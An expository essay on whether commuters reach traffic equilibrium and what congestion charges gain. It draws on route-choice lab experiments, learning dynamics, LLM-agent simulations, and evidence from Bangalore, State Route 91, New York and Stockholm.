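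### Do people find the equilibrium?

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2m with m people on the main road, and 12 + 3s with s people on the side road. Each trip earned 40 points minus the travel time, and the experimenters converted the points into money. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, so every trip takes 30 and earns 10 points.

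On average, people came very close to this. The mean number on the side road was 5.98 in the six sessions where subjects learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they saw the times on both roads. But in every group the number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9 people. Showing both travel times reduced the fluctuations only slightly.

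Choosing roads at random with the right probabilities is also an equilibrium of this game, but Selten and colleagues reject it as an explanation of their subjects' behavior because it predicts 72% more changes of road than they observed. About 44% of subjects tended to change roads after a bad trip. Another 14% tended to do the opposite, apparently because they expected others to leave the crowded road. Neither habit has an obvious advantage, and the subjects who switched most often earned less.

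The fluctuations were more costly than selfishness. With s people on the side road, the total travel time is

5s² − 66s + 756.

This total is 540 at the equilibrium and 539 at the optimum, where a seventh person takes the side road, so the price of anarchy is only 1.002. Because the total is quadratic in s, fluctuations around the mean add five times their variance, or about 14 to 16 in these sessions. Failing to coordinate thus added roughly fifteen times the equilibrium's excess over the optimum. The experiment is good evidence about whether people reach equilibrium on average, but selfish choice can do little harm on these roads because the equilibrium is almost optimal.

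Other experiments changed the network and observed how people adapted. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, tested the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, in which a wider road attracts enough traffic to cancel the benefit. Payoffs rose at first, but subjects then changed routes and undermined the gain. In networks based on Braess's paradox, the route changes reduced payoffs, as the theory predicts. Morgan and colleagues report total flows close to equilibrium, with some systematic deviations that a simple learning model can explain.

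*Traffic congestion* (Dechenaux, Mago and Razzolini, 2013) reports an experiment in which the alternative to the road was a metro whose cost per traveller fell as more people used it. Widening the road can then make everybody worse off, because it draws people away from the metro and raises the cost for those who remain. Total flows again came close to equilibrium, but differences between individuals persisted. Some versions of this game have two equilibria, and larger groups had more trouble coordinating on one.

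### A toll in the laboratory

*A Route Choice Experiment With an Efficient Toll* (Hartman, 2007) reports the closest laboratory match to Pigou's two roads. Nine sessions had 18 subjects and one had 17. Subjects chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 + Q minutes when Q people used it. They lost 10 points for each minute of travel, and 50 points were worth a dollar. They played 20 rounds without a toll, then 20 more with a 60-point toll on the bridge.

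| | No toll | Toll of 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number on the bridge | 11 | 5 |
| Average number on the bridge | 10.88 | 5.65 |
| Average travel time (minutes) | 20.20 | 18.51 |
| Travel time above the lowest possible | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with the lowest possible total time | 2% | 48.5% |
| Average points lost per person, including tolls | 202 | about 204 |

The toll removed nine tenths of the waste, even though bridge use was slightly higher than predicted. This was possible because total time is equally low with five or six people on the bridge. Hartman attributes the excess mostly to people adjusting to the new rules. In one session, 13, 8, 7 and 7 people used the bridge in the first four rounds with the toll.

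The last row, calculated from the averages above it, shows that subjects saved about 17 points' worth of time per round but paid about 19 points in tolls, so they were no better off. The entire gain was toll revenue, as the theory predicts for the two roads when demand is 1 or more.

As in Bonn, equilibrium didn't last when a group happened to reach it. One group had exactly 11 people on the bridge in round 3. In the next round two left and six others arrived, bringing the total to 15. Without such fluctuations, travel time in the untolled rounds would have been 9.1% above the minimum instead of 10.2%.

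All groups faced the toll second, so practice could explain part of the improvement. This seems unlikely to matter much, since practice without a toll should bring the number of people on the bridge closer to 11, not to 5 or 6. A more serious limitation is that Hartman gave every subject the same value of time, while real drivers value their time differently.

### No test with a steep cost

Travel times in both experiments rise linearly with traffic. None of the earlier designs that Hartman summarises makes travel time depend on a high power of traffic either, so no laboratory experiment appears to have tested the prediction that waste grows roughly as p / ln p.

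One of those designs does have an abrupt cost. In two experiments by Thorsten Chmura and Thomas Pitz, an odd number of people chose between two routes, and only those on the less crowded one earned anything. Hartman objects that commuters don't simply win or lose. The objection is fair for ordinary roads, but a road with p = 100 comes fairly close to win-or-lose, since a few per cent more traffic turns a quick trip into a very slow one. Participants also tended to switch after a bad result, and frequent switchers again did worse.

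A steep cost would make the fluctuations much more expensive. Suppose that the number of people on Hartman's bridge alternates between 9 and 13, which is about as much variation as he observed. The bridge's travel time could follow his formula or a steeper one that also reaches 20 minutes with 11 people:

| Minutes on the bridge with Q people | Lowest total time | Total time at equilibrium | Average total time when Q alternates between 9 and 13 |
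|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + Q | 330 | 360 | 364 |
| 20 · (Q/11)^4 | 243 | 360 | 434 |
| 20 · (Q/11)^10 | 204 | 360 | 843 |

With an exponent of 10, the price of anarchy in this game is 1.8, but the average total time is 4.1 times the lowest possible. The bounds on the price of anarchy therefore don't limit the time wasted when people keep switching routes. Subjects might not keep switching this much, though. A trip on the bridge takes 106 minutes when 13 people use it, and they might become cautious after a few such trips.

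In the basic game with a demand of 1, mistakes can only lower the total cost. They can raise it when demand is higher and some people are on the constant road, because a group can then put too much traffic on the congestible road.

### Learning rules that never settle

Theory gives another reason to doubt that traffic will converge. Chotibut and colleagues (2020), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, study multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. Each player keeps a weight for each road and chooses roads with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by exp(−εc), where c is that road's cost in the round and ε determines how strongly players react.

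Two identical roads show how this can go wrong. Suppose they carry total traffic N, and the cost of each road equals its traffic. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. If slightly more than half the traffic takes one road, that road costs more and players move away from it. Near the even split, this correction multiplies the imbalance by 1 − εN/2 in each round, so the imbalance dies out only if εN is below 4. Above that, players overreact and traffic starts to swing back and forth.

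At εN = 8, about 98% of the traffic takes one road in one round and the other road in the next. Each road carries half the traffic on average, as at equilibrium, but the total cost is 1.92 times the equilibrium cost. Chotibut and colleagues prove that when the equilibrium split is uneven, enough demand makes the pattern chaotic. The average flows still match the equilibrium, so a lot of waste can go undetected in averages like those from the laboratory.

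A high exponent makes the problem worse. If players use the same rule on a road with cost x^p and a constant road with cost 1, at a demand r above 1, the equilibrium is stable only if

ε · p · (1 − 1/r) < 2.

For a demand of 2, small deviations from the equilibrium grow unless ε is below 4/p. Players who face an exponent of 100 must therefore react a hundredth as strongly as those who face a linear cost.

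Nobody knows how closely commuters follow this rule. The choices of the participants in Bonn fluctuated far less than those of players with a large ε would, and some participants never changed roads, which helps keep traffic steady.

Researchers have recently used language models in place of the students. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) simulated 40 language-model agents choosing between two routes on each of 20 days. The routes took 20 + 3f and 40 + f minutes with f agents on them. On day one, all 40 agents chose the first route, which took 140 minutes. After six days, 15 were on the first route and 25 on the second, and both routes took 65 minutes. The agents then stayed on those routes.

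The agents converged more cleanly than human groups did in 200 rounds, partly because the researchers had prompted them to be reluctant to change and to remember that others were adjusting too. In a companion simulation of departure times, agents that weren't told to be reluctant overreacted to delays, and the group sometimes failed to converge. The equilibrium in the route-choice game is also less than 1% worse than the optimum, so the simulation barely tests the inefficiency of selfish routing.

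Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, varied the information given to LLM agents in a game based on Braess's paradox. Agents came closer to equilibrium when the prompt summarised past rounds instead of reproducing the full conversation, and when it included how much better the best route would have been instead of only the payoff. They also switched routes less when they were told less about other agents' choices. Other ways of describing the same history led to large departures from equilibrium. The wording of the prompt can therefore change how stable traffic appears in such a simulation.

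### Charging commuters in Bangalore

Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, studied drivers in one of the most congested cities in India. His surveyors approached drivers of cars, motorcycles and scooters at petrol stations, and 2,299 people installed an app that logged their trips. He then enrolled 497 of them in an experiment with real money, in which the app deducted charges from each participant's prepaid account according to when and where they drove.

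One set of charges depended on departure time. For three weeks, some participants paid up to 12 or 24 rupees per kilometre at the height of the rush hour, and less before and after it. Before the morning peak, they left about three to four minutes earlier on average. The estimated response after the peak was too imprecise to say much about.

The other set of charges applied to 254 participants and resembled a toll on the faster of two roads. Kreindler drew a small circle on each person's usual route and charged 80 or 160 rupees for driving through it. A free detour took 3 to 14 minutes longer. Among people charged in the first week, use of the detour rose to 40%, compared with 12% among those who had not yet been charged.

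After the charges ended, about 20% of the first group's trips still used the detour. People who had already used a detour before the experiment showed the same persistence, so discovering a new route probably doesn't fully explain it. Kreindler attributes it to a cost of switching, which Wardrop's condition leaves out. He estimates this cost at 82 rupees, or half an hour's average wage.

In the experiment's main estimate, drivers will also pay 595 rupees to save an hour, which is 3.6 times the average hourly wage in the sample. This estimate is fragile. In a phone survey, about half of the participants under charges couldn't recall how their charges worked. If half of them had been ignoring the charges altogether, the estimate would fall to 29 rupees per hour. Participants also believed that detours took nearly twice as long as Google Maps indicated.

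The experiment also cannot show how many trips a toll would prevent, because Kreindler charged participants even on days without any trips. This rule was meant to stop people from leaving their phones at home, but it also removed much of the incentive to stay at home.

### How traffic slows Bangalore down

To estimate the gain from a citywide charge, Kreindler needed to know how much drivers delay one another. He used about 140,000 trips from 1,774 app users to measure traffic density (the number of vehicles on the road at once). He compared this with travel times on 30 routes, collected from Google Maps every 20 minutes. Because demand rises and falls predictably over the day, comparing different hours shows how delay responds to traffic.

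In Bangalore, delay rose almost linearly with traffic density, even during the rush hour. When Kreindler fitted delay as a power of density, he could rule out an exponent of 1.06 or higher. He expects delay to rise more steeply at some still higher density, once vehicles begin to block junctions, but Bangalore's traffic doesn't usually get that dense.

Density is not the same as the hourly flow in the Bureau of Public Roads formula. Suppose a kilometre takes a + bD minutes at density D. In steady traffic, the flow is density times speed, or D/(a + bD). The travel time in terms of the flow q is then

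a/(1 − bq),

which rises ever more steeply as q approaches 1/b. So the exponent of about 1 applies to density, and the curve for flow is steeper. It is still less steep than the Bureau of Public Roads formula with exponent 4 under most conditions. Where traffic doubles travel time, for example, 1% more flow adds 1% to the travel time on this curve and 2% under the formula. The two become equally sensitive only when a trip takes four times as long as on an empty road.

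These percentages also give the externality as a multiple of the driver's own travel time. On the congestible road in Pigou's game, that multiple is p at every load. Kreindler estimates that a 7-kilometre trip starting at 9 a.m. takes 26 minutes and adds 14.6 minutes to the total driving time in the city, a multiple of 0.56. The same trip at 7 a.m. adds only 1.3 minutes. He cites studies that put the multiple at 0.66 in Rome and about 1.6 on highways in Beijing. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but none of these multiples is close to 10.

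Anderson and Davis find no evidence of hypercongestion, the state in which adding vehicles to a road reduces the number that get through. They infer that efficient tolls should be substantially lower than models with hypercongestion imply.

### Why the optimal charge gains so little

Kreindler used the measured delays and his estimates of commuters' preferences to simulate the morning rush hour. He compared the equilibrium without charges to one where everyone pays for the delay they cause, which depends on departure time and trip length. The simulation assumes that collecting the charge costs nothing and that commuters get all the money back.

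The optimal charge shortens the average trip from 37.5 to 35.0 minutes, which cuts the time lost to congestion by 17%. But people have to travel at times that suit them less, and this inconvenience offsets about two thirds of the value of the time saved. The remaining benefit is 8.9 rupees per commuter, or 2.3% of the total cost of a trip (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 9.1%). People who travel at the height of the rush hour are worse off even after an equal refund, which can't happen on Pigou's two roads.

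The gain is small partly because delay rises almost linearly with density. Moving a trip helps only to the extent that it causes less delay at the new time than at the old one. If travel time per kilometre is a + bD^v at density D, an additional vehicle delays the others by v·b·D^v in total. If density is 10% lower at the new time, the delay caused there is 10% smaller for v = 1, 34% smaller for v = 4 and 65% smaller for v = 10. Bangalore's commuters were willing to shift by only a few minutes, over which density hardly changes, so with a near-linear relation their shifts would reduce delay only slightly.

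The simulations support this. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1, the gain falls from 2.3% to 0.1%, and with 1.5 it rises to 11.6%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the curve's shape because Kreindler kept the other coefficients fixed, so the larger exponent also makes the delay 46% longer at the highest density in his data. He finds elsewhere that the gain has an elasticity of 2.3 with respect to peak delay, so 46% more delay would by itself more than double the gain. The shape would then account for roughly another doubling.

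Most of this evidence concerns when people travel, but Pigou's drivers choose a route. Kreindler also has some evidence on route choice. For 44% of the regular commuters, one route was fastest at every hour of the day. The others moved away from their most congestible route during the rush hour, as the two-road game predicts. But their alternatives became congested almost as easily, so the sensitivity of travel time to traffic changed by at most 14%. Unlike Pigou's drivers, these commuters could rarely choose between a road that slows sharply with traffic and one that doesn't. When Kreindler adds a second route that is 15% or 30% more sensitive to traffic, the gain from optimal charges increases.

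### Priced lanes beside free ones

Tolled express lanes next to free lanes resemble Pigou's two roads with a toll on one of them. A well-known example is State Route 91 in Orange County, California, where four express lanes opened in the middle of an existing freeway in 1995. The toll varies with the time of day, and drivers can stay in the free lanes.

The resemblance is misleading in one respect, because the free lanes get congested in the same way as the priced ones. If both sets of lanes have the same travel-time formula and nobody pays, drivers spread out evenly, and this already minimises total travel time. A toll on one set can then only make the total worse. Suppose that there are two equal sets of lanes, that a trip takes 10(1 + x^4) minutes at load x, and that the total demand is 2:

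| Load on the priced lanes | Minutes in the priced lanes | Minutes in the free lanes | Average minutes | Relative value of time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no toll) | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 0.9 | 16.6 | 24.6 | 21.0 | 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 12.4 | 38.6 | 29.4 | 4.5 |

The last column shows when a toll is better than opening all the lanes free of charge. A mild toll breaks even if an hour is worth 1.65 times as much to people in the priced lanes as to those in the free lanes, provided that the revenue is put to good use. A toll that keeps the priced lanes almost free of congestion requires a much larger difference in the value of time, because travel time rises steeply for everyone in the crowded lanes. Even with a toll, drivers in the free lanes can be better off than they were before the new lanes were built.

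Whether priced lanes are worthwhile therefore depends on how much drivers differ, and drivers' use of these lanes provides data on those differences. Kreindler cites Small and colleagues (2005) and Bento and colleagues (2020), who infer the value of time, reliability or urgency from drivers' decisions to pay for a faster lane. These decisions show what a quicker trip is worth to the drivers who buy it, but not how far traffic on the whole road is from the optimum.

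State Route 91 also tested Knight's example of a private road owner. A private company built the express lanes and set the tolls, and its contract restricted the state's freedom to add capacity nearby. Unlike the owner in Knight's example, the company competed with free lanes that got congested, so it had a reason to want that congestion to continue. The county's transportation authority bought the lanes in 2003, which removed the restriction.

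### Charges for entering a city centre

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in the daytime, and less at night. The two-road game is a poor guide to such a charge because it assumes a fixed number of drivers, whereas real drivers can take the subway, go elsewhere or stay at home.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported that vehicle entries to the zone fell by about 27 million, or about 11%, in the first year. Cook and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that average speeds in the zone rose by about 15% in the first months. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval in February 2025, but a judge blocked the attempt that May, and the charge was still in force on its first anniversary.

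A drop in the number of vehicles entering the zone could reflect fewer trips or changed routes, since drivers can avoid the toll by taking the highways along either side of Manhattan. If most of the missing vehicles had gone around, we would expect slower traffic outside the zone. Cook and colleagues found instead that speeds also rose on outside roads that drivers had commonly used to reach it, which suggests that many car trips disappeared or moved to public transport.

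A toll can also speed up traffic without raising welfare, because some drivers give up trips they value. A driver who gives up a trip because of a $9 charge loses between nothing and $9, depending on how much the trip was worth. If the average is halfway between, 27 million fewer entries represent a loss of about $120 million a year. The value of the time saved by everyone else, including bus passengers, has to exceed this loss plus the cost of running the scheme. The toll revenue doesn't count towards this, because it is only a transfer. The city would also have to count cleaner air and fewer accidents, which the routing game leaves out.

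Stockholm has a longer record, having tested a charge from January to July 2006 and reintroduced it permanently in August 2007. Drivers paid each time they crossed a ring around the inner city, and Kreindler notes that the fee was higher in the morning and evening peaks. Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth during the trial. Here too, drivers could avoid the charge by changing route, because the main bypass was exempt, but most of the reduction came from trips that no longer crossed the ring by car.

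Eliasson (2009), in *A Cost–Benefit Analysis of the Stockholm Congestion Charging System*, estimated the charge's effect on welfare from traffic and travel times measured before and during the trial. He concluded that the benefits would repay the investment in about four years. This is more favourable than Kreindler's result for Bangalore, but the two calculations differ in scope. Eliasson's includes lower emissions and fewer accidents, and the charge he studied could remove car trips from the inner city. Kreindler's main simulation counts only commuters' travel and schedule costs, and every commuter still makes the trip. When Kreindler also allowed people to give up driving, the gains remained low for reasonable estimates of how many would do so.
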